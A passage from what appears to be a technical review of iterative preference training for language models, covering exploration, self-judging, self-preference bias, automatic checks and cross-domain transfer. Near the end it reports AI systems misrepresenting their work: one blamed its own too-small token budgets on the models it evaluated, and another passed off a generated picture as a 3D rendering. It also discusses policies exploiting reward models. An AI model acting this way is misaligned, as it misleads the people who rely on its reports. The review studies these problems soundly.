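Human raters would also slow the loop down. Twenty thousand comparisons make about 312 batches, and in the online schedule raters must finish each batch before the next one begins. Ziegler and colleagues abandoned a similar arrangement because they found it too fragile. Larger batches would be easier to manage, but the paper does not measure how much they would reduce the gain.

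### The theoretical case for exploring

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why choosing uncertain pairs should help. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the prompt and answer, with unknown weights. A comparison then provides information only about the features on which the two answers differ. Let $z$ be the vector of those differences. Past comparisons add up in a matrix $V$, and the uncertainty about a new pair is

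$$u(z) = \sqrt{z^\top V^{-1} z}, \qquad V = \lambda I + \sum_i z_i z_i^\top$$

where $\lambda$ is a small positive constant that makes the inverse exist.

Suppose we describe answers about candle wax by two features, their length and whether they warn about synthetic fabric. In each of 99 past comparisons, the two answers differed only in length, by one unit. With $\lambda = 1$, the uncertainty is 0.1 for another such pair and 1 for a pair that differs only in the warning. Comparing three pairs that differ only in the warning would reduce the latter uncertainty to 0.5, while comparing three more that differ only in length would change almost nothing. If the policy rarely mentions fabric, it will take a long time to get the useful pairs by random sampling.

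With $d$ features, the uncertainty can exceed any given level only a limited number of times, roughly in proportion to $d$. A learner that keeps requesting comparisons of the most uncertain pairs therefore eventually has no highly uncertain pairs left. The algorithm of Xiong and colleagues uses two policies to find such pairs. The main policy gives the best answers it can under the current reward model. The second, called the enhancer, is chosen to produce answers whose comparison with the main policy's is most uncertain, but it may differ from the main policy only as far as the expected information justifies.

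Leaving out constants and logarithms, this finds a policy within a distance $g$ of the best one after

$$\frac{d^2}{\gamma^2 g^2}$$

comparisons, where $\gamma$ is smaller when some answers are so much better than others that judges almost always agree. Halving the distance takes four times as many comparisons. The formula contains no term for how well an existing dataset covers good answers. If the second answer always comes from the starting model instead, the guarantee does need such a dataset.

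That difference matters because good coverage is unlikely for long texts. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) measured an average KL divergence of 456 nats between two chat models of the same family, Gemma-7B and Gemma-2B. Comparisons of one model's answers may therefore include almost nothing the other would write. Ye, Xiong and colleagues also extended the theory to preferences that no single score can describe, including circular ones.

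The theory supports the direction of the DeepMind result but does not predict its size. There is no exact formula for a neural network's uncertainty, so the spread of an ensemble has to replace $u(z)$. Xiong and colleagues suggest simpler substitutes for the enhancer, such as another saved version of the policy, a different sampling temperature or best-of-n sampling. Anthropic and Meta had already used such methods to make their pairs more varied.

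Even so, exploration cannot make up for a policy's poor coverage, because judges can compare only answers that the policy writes.

### Tests of other ways to choose

Asghari and colleagues say they did not aim to give enough detail for others to reproduce their results, so the closest checks come from related methods. In an earlier experiment where only the reward model learned and the policy stayed fixed, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*) found that the maximum-variance rule needed more comparisons than double Thompson sampling, which picks two members of the ensemble at random and compares the answer each rates highest. They suggested that the variance rule wastes comparisons on answers already known to be poor. Asghari and colleagues later went back to the variance rule without comparing the two. The waste may matter less when the policy keeps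 improving, because it then produces fewer poor answers.

*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) applies the idea to prompts. An ensemble votes on the best of 20 answers to each prompt. A judge compares two of the answers if the ensemble's members disagree, and the ensemble supplies the label if they mostly agree. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval, in per cent, with the number of labels from the judge in brackets. SEA, an earlier method, chooses uncertain pairs but does not select prompts this way.

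| Model | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.9 (64,000) | 14.2 (45,300) | 15.3 (31,500) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.8 (64,000) | 11.5 (45,300) | 11.7 (27,300) |
| Llama-3-8B | 40.5 (38,400) | 44.4 (27,300) | 44.4 (18,300) |

AERO matched or beat online DPO with about half the labels. When Singhal and colleagues instead picked the same share of prompts at random for the judge, results on the Llama-3.2-1B model were worse in all three runs, so the selection itself helped. But they trained the 8-billion-parameter model only once, and their judge was a reward model that always gave the same verdict on a pair, so its labels lacked the noise that Gleave and Irving faced.

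*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion, that active selection gave almost no improvement in win rate over random pairs. The experiments used online DPO to train four models of up to 7 billion parameters, with several reward models and GPT-5 models as judges. Each cycle took about 20 times as long with active selection, and its one clear benefit was stability. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness with one of the judges, some runs with random pairs collapsed, so the model lost an average of 9.6 points on general benchmarks, whereas it lost nothing with active selection.

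The tested method picks prompts on which the policy's answers are most unpredictable, then picks the pairs with the largest gap in the policy's implied reward. Unlike the DeepMind method, it does not measure disagreement between plausible reward models, and its second step favours pairs that the policy already ranks with confidence. The result is a good reason to include random selection as a baseline, but it does not show that selection by ensemble fails.

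Pairs with a large gap in quality can still be useful for training the policy. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared selection rules on answers from 30 open models, with a language model as judge. The best datasets came from two rules that pick pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. These datasets matched those built by fixed rules with as little as one-sixth of the labels. The two rules also beat the maximum-variance rule.

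This is consistent with the DeepMind result, because a pair can serve two purposes. An uncertain pair gives the reward model new information, while a pair with a clear difference gives the policy a reliable training example. The DeepMind algorithm sends the judge the pair on which the ensemble disagrees most, and also trains the policy on the answers with the highest and lowest scores. AERO similarly sends uncertain pairs to the judge and has the ensemble label those it can predict confidently.

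## Rounds judged by models or automatic checks

AERO halved the number of labels by using an ensemble to judge the easy pairs. Many projects go further and collect no human comparisons after the start. Instead, a model or a program selects the answers the policy learns from, which makes each round inexpensive. But these rounds add no new information about what people prefer, so the policy can only learn what the judge already captures.

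### A fixed reward model

Open-source groups began running the loop this way because they could not afford annotators. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives a complete recipe. They trained a reward model on public preference datasets and kept it fixed. They then ran three rounds of DPO, starting from their own SFT version of Llama 3 8B. Each round used 20,000 prompts and trained on the policy's highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt.

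Each round continued from the previous policy, which halved the training time, and the team saw no harm from it. The same practice did serious harm in the simulation by Wolf and colleagues. However, the team ran only three short rounds and kept the SFT model as the DPO reference throughout, which limits the build-up from one round to the next.

The table gives the results in per cent. AlpacaEval corrects for length and ArenaHard, as used here, does not.

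| Training | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 10.2 | 5.6 | 74.2 |
| DPO on an existing dataset | 22.5 | 22.4 | 79.8 |
| Three rounds of DPO | 31.3 | 29.1 | 80.7 |
| The same with a length penalty | 38.1 | 22.1 | 78.8 |
| The same with another reward model, UltraRM-13B | 20.7 | 24.3 | 78.9 |

Training on fresh answers clearly helped, even without new human labels. But the results depend heavily on the reward model, as the last row shows. UltraRM-13B favours long answers more strongly, and three rounds of training against it gave a lower AlpacaEval score than DPO on old data. Dong and colleagues also had a version that scored 44.8 on AlpacaEval, but its scores on academic tests had dropped significantly. They presented a different version, and still relied on human judgment for the final choice, having people evaluate answers to randomly chosen prompts.

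### Updating the reward model without new labels

A fixed reward model goes stale as the policy changes. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, update it using the policy's own progress in place of human comparisons. They started from Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the reward model that Dong and colleagues had released. Their method, Mutual-Taught, alternates between the two models:

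1. DPO trains the policy on those of its answers that the reward model ranks best and worst.
2. The team compares saved versions of the new policy with the old policy on a validation set, using the reward model's scores. It keeps the version that wins most often, or stops if none wins often enough.
3. The old and new policies both answer another set of prompts. In each pair, the new policy's answer counts as the preferred one.
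4. The team drops pairs in which the reward model scores the new answer much lower than the old one, by at least one standard deviation of the old policy's scores.
5. The reward model trains on the remaining pairs, mixed with pairs that the original reward model had ranked. It then ranks the answers for the next policy update.

Mutual-Taught raised the policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 23.1% to 38.4% after one policy update and to 54.1% after the second, which used the updated reward model. Three rounds of DPO with the fixed reward model reached 47.2%, although they used more of the data to train the policy. On ArenaHard, Mutual-Taught scored 38.4% and DPO scored 34.7%, but Mutual-Taught's answers were about a fifth longer.

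The reward model also improved. Its accuracy on RewardBench rose from 84.7% to 87.0%, almost entirely because its accuracy on reasoning questions rose from 86.4% to 95.7%. RewardBench predicts training results poorly, so a second test by Shi and colleagues is more convincing. They trained a different policy, Mistral-7B, with each reward model, and it scored 42.0% on AlpacaEval with the original and 46.8% with the updated one.

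The method assumes that the new policy's answers are better than the old policy's. This is reasonable while training is working, but it fails when the policy has learned to exploit the reward model. If the policy writes longer answers because the reward model overrates them, step 3 labels the longer answer as preferred, which strengthens the reward model's bias. A human judge would sometimes have chosen the shorter one. The safeguards in steps 2 and 4 cannot catch this, because both rely on the biased scores. Roe and colleagues labelled the newest answers as preferred in the same way when they made traits grow from round to round. Shi and colleagues accept that overoptimisation may occur if the process runs without limit, and they evaluated their policies with GPT-4 rather than human judges.

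### The policy as its own judge

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan and colleagues, 2024) removed the separate reward model. The policy writes several answers, then follows an instruction to grade each one. The answers with the highest and lowest grades form a pair for DPO, and the updated policy writes and grades the answers in the next round. Meta-Rewarding, a successor from the same year, also trains the model's judging directly by having it assess its own judgments.

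According to Shi and colleagues, this approach needs a strong base model or earlier training on examples of judging. When they ran Meta-Rewarding on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its AlpacaEval win rate rose from 23.1% to 34.2%, 36.4% and then 37.5% over three rounds. The final result was almost ten points below DPO with a fixed reward model. The comparison comes from the developers of a rival method, but other measurements of self-judging also show gains levelling off early.

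*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2025) uses the reward implicit in every DPO-trained policy as the judge. This reward, computed from the policy's own probabilities, is used to rank the policy's new answers for another round of DPO.

In the ideal case, the rewards from successive DPO rounds add up, so a second round with the same reward ends at the policy that the first would have reached with $\beta$ halved. Any benefit from the second round must therefore come from differences between actual training and this ideal. For example, the implied reward may sensibly rank new answers that the original comparisons did not include. But the second round also counts the implied reward's mistakes twice, and Razin and colleagues found that implied rewards generalize poorly to reworded answers.

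### What self-judging requires

Self-improvement is usually said to require that a model judge better than it generates. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made this measurable by defining the generation-verification gap as the average quality of the answers that remain after the model has filtered its own output, minus the average quality of all its answers.

For answers that are simply right or wrong, the condition is easy to work out. Let $p$ be the share of right answers, and suppose the judge accepts a fraction $a$ of the right ones and $b$ of the wrong ones. The share of right answers among those accepted is

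$$p' = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

This is higher than $p$ whenever $a$ is greater than $b$. Filtering with a judge that accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones raises accuracy from 50% to 67%. The judge can help even if it is right less often than the writer. If 90% of the answers are right, the same judge gives a correct verdict only 78% of the time, yet filtering still raises accuracy to 95%. "Judging better than generating" is therefore a loose description of the requirement, which is only that the judge accept right answers more often than wrong ones.

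Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from base models of the Qwen, Llama and Yi families and had a model give one verdict on each. On mathematics, the gap was zero or negative for the smallest models with nearly every way of asking for a verdict. Medium-sized and large models had a positive gap when they explained their reasoning before giving a verdict, but some medium-sized ones had none when they only labelled the answer correct or incorrect. With the same judge, the gap shrank when a stronger model wrote the answers, because its mistakes are harder to spot.

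On trivia questions there was almost no gap at any size. Qwen2-72B answered 41.5% of them correctly, and filtering added less than 0.3 points. Song and colleagues argue that checking adds little here because a model has either learned the fact or not. On four-by-four sudoku puzzles, Qwen2-72B improved from 8.8% to 25.8%, but the 7-billion-parameter version gained nothing, even though sudoku should be an ideal case because a finished grid is easy to check and hard to produce. Even a simple check takes some ability to reason, and small models may rarely have seen sudoku solutions being checked in their pretraining data.

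The trivia result seems to conflict with *The Future of Facts*, which reports that models learn to recognise a fact before they can recall it. The researchers taught invented facts to models from four families and found this order every time. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar pattern on real data such as share prices and basketball scores. But these tests gave the model a candidate answer, while Song and colleagues filtered answers that the model had written, so their filtering could not find a name that the model recognised but never wrote.

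The same paper reports another weakness of models as fact-checkers. After the researchers replaced a fact with a new version, the models began giving the new answer, but as judges they accepted both the old and new answers. A filter that relied on such a judge would let outdated answers through.

Agreement between a model's samples can replace the verdict of a judge or checker. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) treats the most common final answer as correct, which was more accurate than a single answer on three test sets. The method reinforces whichever answer the model already favors. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one right and one wrong. If the model is right 60% of the time, a majority of five samples is right 68% of the time. If it is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 32% of the time, and training on the vote makes the model worse on that question.

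### Why the gap closes

Song and colleagues then trained four Qwen1.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on their own filtered answers to GSM8K questions. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every model size. When the 7-billion-parameter model judged answers with a simple label, the gap disappeared after one round.

Filtering removes the mistakes the judge can recognise, so the mistakes that remain are mostly ones it accepts. If the judge always gives the same verdict on the same answer and the policy learns the filtered answers perfectly, the judge has nothing left to reject after one round. Reaching that point takes more rounds if the judge's verdicts vary from one run to the next.

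The policy's answers also became less varied. The chance that at least one sample was right rose when few samples were drawn but fell when many were drawn. The judge had probably rejected some rare but correct answers, and the policy then stopped producing them. Some of the apparent self-improvement came only from learning to put answers in the format that the test expected, which is why the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models gained more in the first round than the gap could explain.

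Combining different kinds of verdict helps somewhat. For Qwen2-72B, the best single method had a gap of 2.5 points on GSM8K, and keeping only answers that passed all three methods raised it to 3.7. These are base models from 2023 and 2024, and the figures for current models are surely different. But the reason for the levelling-off does not depend on model size, and it explains why projects that keep improving usually bring in outside information, either new human comparisons or known answers.

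### Self-preference

A judge may also favour an answer because it wrote that answer itself. This bias is hard to measure. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early tests did not separate it from real differences in quality, since a model whose answers are always better than a weak rival's is right to prefer them every time.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, avoided the problem by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing who had written them. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did, so the answer won 17 percentage points more of its comparisons. All eight models favoured their own answers, with or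 without a rubric. Telling the models who had written each answer reduced the bias by only 0.09 positions. The bias was about half as large in simulated consultations with patients.

This method compares models only with one another, so it cannot show whose ranking is closer to a doctor's. A model that has learned something false may write it in an answer and then approve of it as a judge, which would look the same in these figures. Things other than quality can also sway model judges. In earlier work that Ansari and colleagues describe, model judges favoured AI-written clinical answers over human ones, a preference that seemed to depend on the answers' length and language. In one experiment, long answers still scored highly when paired with unrelated questions. Using a stronger judge may not help. *When AI Grades AI* (Tech Times, 2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and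 colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes made it worse.

If a judge adds the same bonus to every answer its own model writes, and all the answers to a prompt come from that model, the bonus doesn't change their ranking. The bonus does harm when the judge compares the policy's answers with those of people or other models, and when it accepts every answer above a fixed grade. In Song and colleagues' tests, the most common grade that models gave their own answers was 10 out of 10.

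Another part of the bias does not cancel. Ansari and colleagues cite earlier work showing that models rate text more highly than people do when the text is predictable to the model. Such a judge favours the most typical of a policy's own answers, so each round would make the answers more alike. They recommend panels of judges from different model families, which should weaken preferences specific to one family but not those that all models share.

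### Automatic checks

A program that compares a final answer with the known solution avoids the biases of a model judge. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) was an early paper to use this kind of check in iterative training. The policy wrote several worked solutions to each problem, the program sorted them into right and wrong, and DPO trained the policy on pairs of one right and one wrong solution. Over several rounds, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 55.6% to 81.6%.

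Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, applied the idea to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using 8,000 competition-style problems and six rounds. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 32.0% to 48.2%. Two models that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning on a similar number of problems scored 46.9% and 47.7%, although the paper's introduction gives 48.8% for the first. These differences are too small to rank the methods, because two of the benchmarks have only 40 and 30 problems, and a single problem in either changes the average by half a point or more. The methods differ more clearly in compute. The DPO runs took about a day on four GPUs, while one of the reinforcement-learning runs took a day and a half on 32.

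Even with accurate labels, performance had almost levelled off after three rounds. The team therefore raised the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 and then 1.2 to get more varied answers, which improved performance further. Automatic checks also work only if the model produces some correct answers. In a separate test with a single round of DPO, Qwen2.5-7B improved at best from 56.7% to 64.0% on four benchmarks, while Llama 3.1 8B went only from 25.4% to 26.5%. Tu and colleagues think that DPO explores too little for long training runs and that reinforcement learning may be better for those.

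Since DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, reinforcement learning with automatic checks has replaced much of the preference-based training for mathematics, code and following precise instructions. Open-ended chat still needs a reward model or a language model to judge it, sometimes with a rubric. Olmo 3's chat results fell during its last training stage, which suggests that neither kind of training completely replaces the other.

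Checking only the final answer also gives full reward to faulty reasoning that ends in the right number. Tu and colleagues tried a reward model that scores each step, trained on labels from DeepSeek-V3, and rated each solution by its worst step. The policy could exploit this model, a problem the automatic check had removed, so they had to add wrong solutions with high scores to the rejected answers.

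Some qualities can't be checked against a known answer. *The Future of Facts* includes aesthetic judgment among them because it resists objective measurement. Much professional work also lacks a known answer. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on everyday tasks from Epoch AI, a research group. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was evaluating too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A program that checked only whether the experiment ran and produced a report would have passed this work. Claude Fable 5.1, asked for a chart in Epoch's style and given many examples, produced one too cluttered to read easily.

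More elaborate automatic judges may narrow this gap. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an agent that judges work on a benchmark of freelance projects by opening the files in real applications and inspecting them as a client would. The Center still concludes that human judges are necessary. In one project, a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a real rendering of the 3D model, which was untextured and badly formed.

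## What carries over to other domains and languages

Nobody can collect comparisons for every subject and language in which people will use a model. To find out whether the training still helps outside the comparisons, developers need to test both the reward model and the fine-tuned policy. They can check whether the reward model ranks answers correctly in a new domain by using pairs that people have already judged. To check whether the policy writes better answers there, someone has to judge the answers it produces.

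A reward model that ranks answers well in a new domain does not guarantee a better policy there. Reward models of similar accuracy have produced very different policies even in the domain they were trained on, and training can lead a policy to produce answers that the reward model overrates and that no test pair contained. A policy can also improve in a domain where nobody used the reward model, because a general habit such as following the instruction transfers.

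### Early evidence, 2020 to 2022

Stiennon and colleagues tested their Reddit-trained policies on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Policies trained on human feedback carried over much better than policies trained by imitation. At similar summary lengths, the 6.7-billion-parameter policy nearly matched a T5 model fine-tuned on news summaries. It also came close to the human-written references, but these are a weak standard, since the labelers preferred the first three sentences of an article to its reference summary.

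In 2022, OpenAI reported that InstructGPT followed some instructions about code and some written in languages that were rare in its fine-tuning data. The evidence was mostly individual examples, so it does not show how often the model succeeded.

Bai and colleagues found that transfer between helpfulness and harmlessness can fail badly. They trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons and varied the share about helpfulness from none to all. Models trained only on helpfulness scored far below 50% on harmlessness, and the reverse was also true. Chance is about 50%, so what these models had learned led them to prefer the wrong reply more often than guessing would. If someone asks for help planning a bank robbery, for example, the more helpful reply is usually the more harmful one.

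Training on both kinds of comparison solved this, and larger models were less sensitive to the balance. Giving the harmlessness comparisons ten times the weight reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. Large reward models trained on a mixture of conversation comparisons and the summary comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues did as well on each as models trained on that kind alone.

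Bai and colleagues also ran RLHF on models that had been fine-tuned on Python code, using comparisons that contained almost no Python. This made large models better at writing functions that pass tests but made small models worse. The gains were modest, and putting a couple of code examples in the original model's prompt worked slightly better than RLHF. Training on conversation probably made an existing skill easier to use and added little to it.

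### Reusing a reward model in another language

In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on human ratings in one language and used them to improve policies in another. Their main test was summarisation in six languages, with about 7,700 to 14,000 rated summaries in each. The policies were versions of mT5-XL, a multilingual model with 3.7 billion parameters, and had already learned to summarise in the target language by supervised fine-tuning.

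The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which Google's PaLM 2-L preferred the reward model's top pick from 64 summaries over the SFT model's usual output.

| Language of the summaries | Reward model in the same language | English reward model | Weakest reward model from another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 52.3 | 56.4 | 46.5 (Vietnamese) |
| English | 55.5 | 55.5 | 46.5 (Russian) |
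| Spanish | 62.4 | 66.1 | 59.2 (Russian) |
| Russian | 63.6 | 70.7 | 65.6 (Vietnamese) |
| Turkish | 60.4 | 67.2 | 59.0 (Russian) |
| Vietnamese | 58.0 | 63.1 | 56.3 (Russian) |

Changing the language did not lower the results on average: the 30 pairings of different languages averaged 58.8%, and the six same-language pairings averaged 58.7%. The English reward model beat the local one in all five other languages, perhaps partly because it was trained on at least 60% more ratings. But four of the 30 pairings fell below 50%, so a badly chosen source language can make the summaries worse.

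Native or advanced speakers compared English and Spanish summaries from policies improved by best-of-n sampling or PPO. They preferred the improved summaries in all 24 combinations, with win rates from 51.9% to 69.0%. Each win rate is based on only 100 or 250 comparisons, so most of the differences between reward models are too small to trust, but the consistent preference for the improved summaries is convincing.

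Surprisingly, a reward model trained in another language can beat one trained in the policy's own language. Wu and colleagues suggest that each reward model scores certain words of its own language too highly, and that a policy writing in another language rarely produces those words and so cannot exploit them. Their evidence is that word counts alone predict a reward model's scores slightly better in its own language, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 against 0.63, but this difference is too small to settle the question. Translating the ratings and training a new reward model on them gave a slightly lower average win rate, 57.5%.

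Ranking accuracy barely predicted which reward models would help. Wu and colleagues ranked the reward models by their accuracy in each target language and by the win rates they produced, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.1, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The Vietnamese reward model was about as accurate in Vietnamese as always guessing the more common rating, yet the responses it picked in that language won 58% of the time. A weak signal can evidently be useful for choosing among 64 samples.

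### From chat to mathematics, but not back

A policy can also improve on a benchmark when its training prompts come from a different domain. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base on sets of 5,000 prompts. Each set contained competition mathematics, web questions mostly about science and engineering, or open-ended chat requests. The reward came either from checking the final answer or from an 8-billion-parameter reward model that was never given the correct answer. The table gives percentage scores on benchmarks of mathematics (MATH500), code (HumanEval) and chat (AlpacaEval and ArenaHard).

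| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, answer check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions, answer check | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

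Training on chat improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, except on the hardest competition problems, where the scores were 11.7% and 14.3% respectively. Chat quality was far lower after training on mathematics. Switching to the reward model on mathematics prompts hardly helped, because two answers to such a problem differ little except in whether they are correct. Good chat required both a reward that measures qualities other than correctness and prompts whose answers can differ in those qualities.

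Better formatting explains little of the improvement in mathematics. In the runs that Yin and colleagues analysed, only 1.8% of MATH500 answers were initially correct but in the wrong format, while reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20%. The similar gains from different prompts suggest that the base model already had much of the ability. The experiment shows that a policy's gains transfer, but it cannot show whether a reward model's gains do, because it did not control which subjects the reward model was trained on.

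Imitation transferred much worse, with supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 chat conversations lowering the MATH500 score from 71.6% to 46.2%. This agrees with the earlier result on news summaries, but the score may have dropped because the conversations, which came from an existing dataset, were worse than the model's own answers.

### Training on one preference dataset and testing on the others

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most systematic evidence on ranking accuracy. The study used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. Each reward model was trained on one dataset, then tested without any adjustment on unseen pairs from that dataset and from the other two in its group. The tables show the percentage accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the datasets' own labels.

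| Trained on | Anthropic Helpful | HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 72.6 | 67.8 | 71.5 |
| HelpSteer3 | 61.0 | 79.3 | 73.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 64.7 | 71.3 | 77.3 |

| Trained on | Anthropic Harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.5 | 92.6 | 90.2 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.9 | 89.3 | 81.2 |
| RAIL | 70.2 | 96.5 | 91.1 |

Across the Llama and Qwen models tested, reward models trained on a different dataset were on average 5.2 points less accurate than those trained on the target dataset. But training on the target dataset was not always the best choice. Models trained on Anthropic Harmless or RAIL ranked the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs more accurately than the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, which did poorly on the other two datasets.

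The study mainly examines weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels data for a larger one. This simulates a future in which people supervise models more capable than themselves. Le and colleagues trained a "teacher" of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on half of each dataset, had it label the other half, and trained an 8-billion-parameter "student" on those labels. They used six datasets and two model families, for a total of 12 tests on the dataset the student was trained on and 24 on unfamiliar ones.

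With the basic method, gains on familiar tests usually carried over to unfamiliar ones, despite the paper's title. Students outperformed their teachers on familiar tests in nine of 12 cases. On 18 unfamiliar tests, those nine students outperformed their teachers 17 times and tied once, and 11 of their leads were larger than on the familiar tests. A few of the leads were under one point, which is within the variation between runs. A variant that encourages confident predictions was less reliable. Seven of its students outperformed their teachers on familiar tests, but those students did worse than their teachers on four of 14 unfamiliar tests.

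The bigger problem is that a student can beat its teacher and still do little better than guessing. The Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 was right on 75.7% of pairs from that dataset but only 54.4% of pairs from Anthropic Helpful, where its teacher was right on 53.0%. Students were on average 6.4 points less accurate on unfamiliar datasets than models trained on those datasets. Weak labels were not the main cause, since 5.2 points of that gap remained when the original labels replaced the teacher's.

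Le and colleagues suspect that training on one dataset pulls the network's internal representations towards features peculiar to it. Their remedy, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the starting model and trains the student on

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} + \lambda D$$

where $D$ is the average squared distance between the student's internal state and the copy's, measured on the tokens of the answers. This reduced the shortfall on unfamiliar datasets from 6.4 to 5.5 points. It removed most of the loss due to weak labels, but the loss from changing datasets stayed.

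Selection also gets worse when the student is trained on a different dataset. A student trained on UltraFeedback picked the best of four UltraFeedback answers 53.6% of the time, compared with 45.2% for one trained on HelpSteer3. ANCHOR raised the HelpSteer3 student's rate to 48.9%. Le and colleagues did not train policies against these reward models, leaving that for later work.

Reward models that write critiques do not clearly transfer better. *RM-OPD* (2026) merged the skills of several specialist models into one. The merged model's accuracy on ordinary chat pairs, which were outside the specialist subjects, rose only from 59.4% to 61.0%. Compared with a model trained on all the subjects at once, it was better at picking the best of several pieces of creative writing but worse at comparing two.

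### Why DPO's implied reward depends on wording

The reward implied by a DPO-trained policy depends more on exact wording than a separate reward model's score does. Razin and colleagues traced this to how each training update spreads to other answers, assuming that the network's internal representations stay fixed. After one step on a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, the separate reward model's score for some other answer $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ changes by

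$$\Delta r(\bar x, \bar y) = \eta\, g\, \big\langle h(\bar x, \bar y),\ h(x, y_c) - h(x, y_r) \big\rangle$$

Here $h$ is the network's representation of the prompt and answer, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $g$ is the probability the model assigned to the rejected answer being better than the chosen one. A new answer's score rises if its representation is closer to the chosen answer's than to the rejected answer's. Wording affects the score only through $h$, which a paraphrase barely changes.

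The implied reward depends on token probabilities, which must add up to 1. Suppose the policy is about to write the verb in its advice about hardened wax, and gives "scrape" a probability of 0.5 and "chip" 0.3. If training raises "scrape" to 0.7 and the probabilities of the other words shrink in proportion, "chip" drops to 0.18. The log-probability of the answer with "scrape" rises by 0.34, while that of the nearly identical answer with "chip" falls by 0.51.

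In a controlled test, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model to prefer four phrases that agree with a statement to four that disagree. Both learned the phrases perfectly. On reworded answers, the separate reward models were still always right, but the implied rewards nearly always reversed the order and were right about 2% of the time.

The difference is smaller on real data and depends on what changes. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, for six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters trained on UltraFeedback.

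| Test pairs | Separate reward model | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|
| New UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| The same, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |

Implied rewards do not always generalise worse than separate reward models. They did better on new subjects, though nobody has explained why. After training on mathematics alone, neither kind was much use on chat and code, where the separate reward models averaged 50.5% and the implied rewards 51.7%.

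### Training a reward model to ignore the domain

Many domains have plenty of text but no preference comparisons. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) uses that text to adapt a reward model to a new domain. The method, DIAL, trains a network with two outputs. One is the usual score, trained on comparisons from the original domain. The other, the critic, is trained to give higher values to text from the original domain than to text from the new one. Meanwhile, the network is trained to produce representations that the critic cannot separate by domain, which pushes the score to rely on features that both domains share.

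The method rests on a bound on the error in the new domain:

$$\epsilon_{\text{new}} \le \epsilon_{\text{old}} + \frac{K}{2}\, W_1$$

$W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the points of one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other, and $K$ limits how quickly the score can change between nearby points. The comparisons reduce the first term, and the critic helps reduce the second.

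Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The first three rows of the table give accuracy in per cent, and the last gives the correlation with human grades.

| Comparisons from | Tested on | Ordinary training | DIAL | Training on the new domain's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English forum posts | The same kind of posts in Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62.1 | 66.1 | 65.9 |
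| Posts rewritten formally | Posts as people wrote them | 67.1 | 70.3 | 72.7 |
| Ten safety examples | The full safety dataset | 84.5 | 92.0 | 100 |
| Fragments of student arguments | Whole student essays | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.86 |

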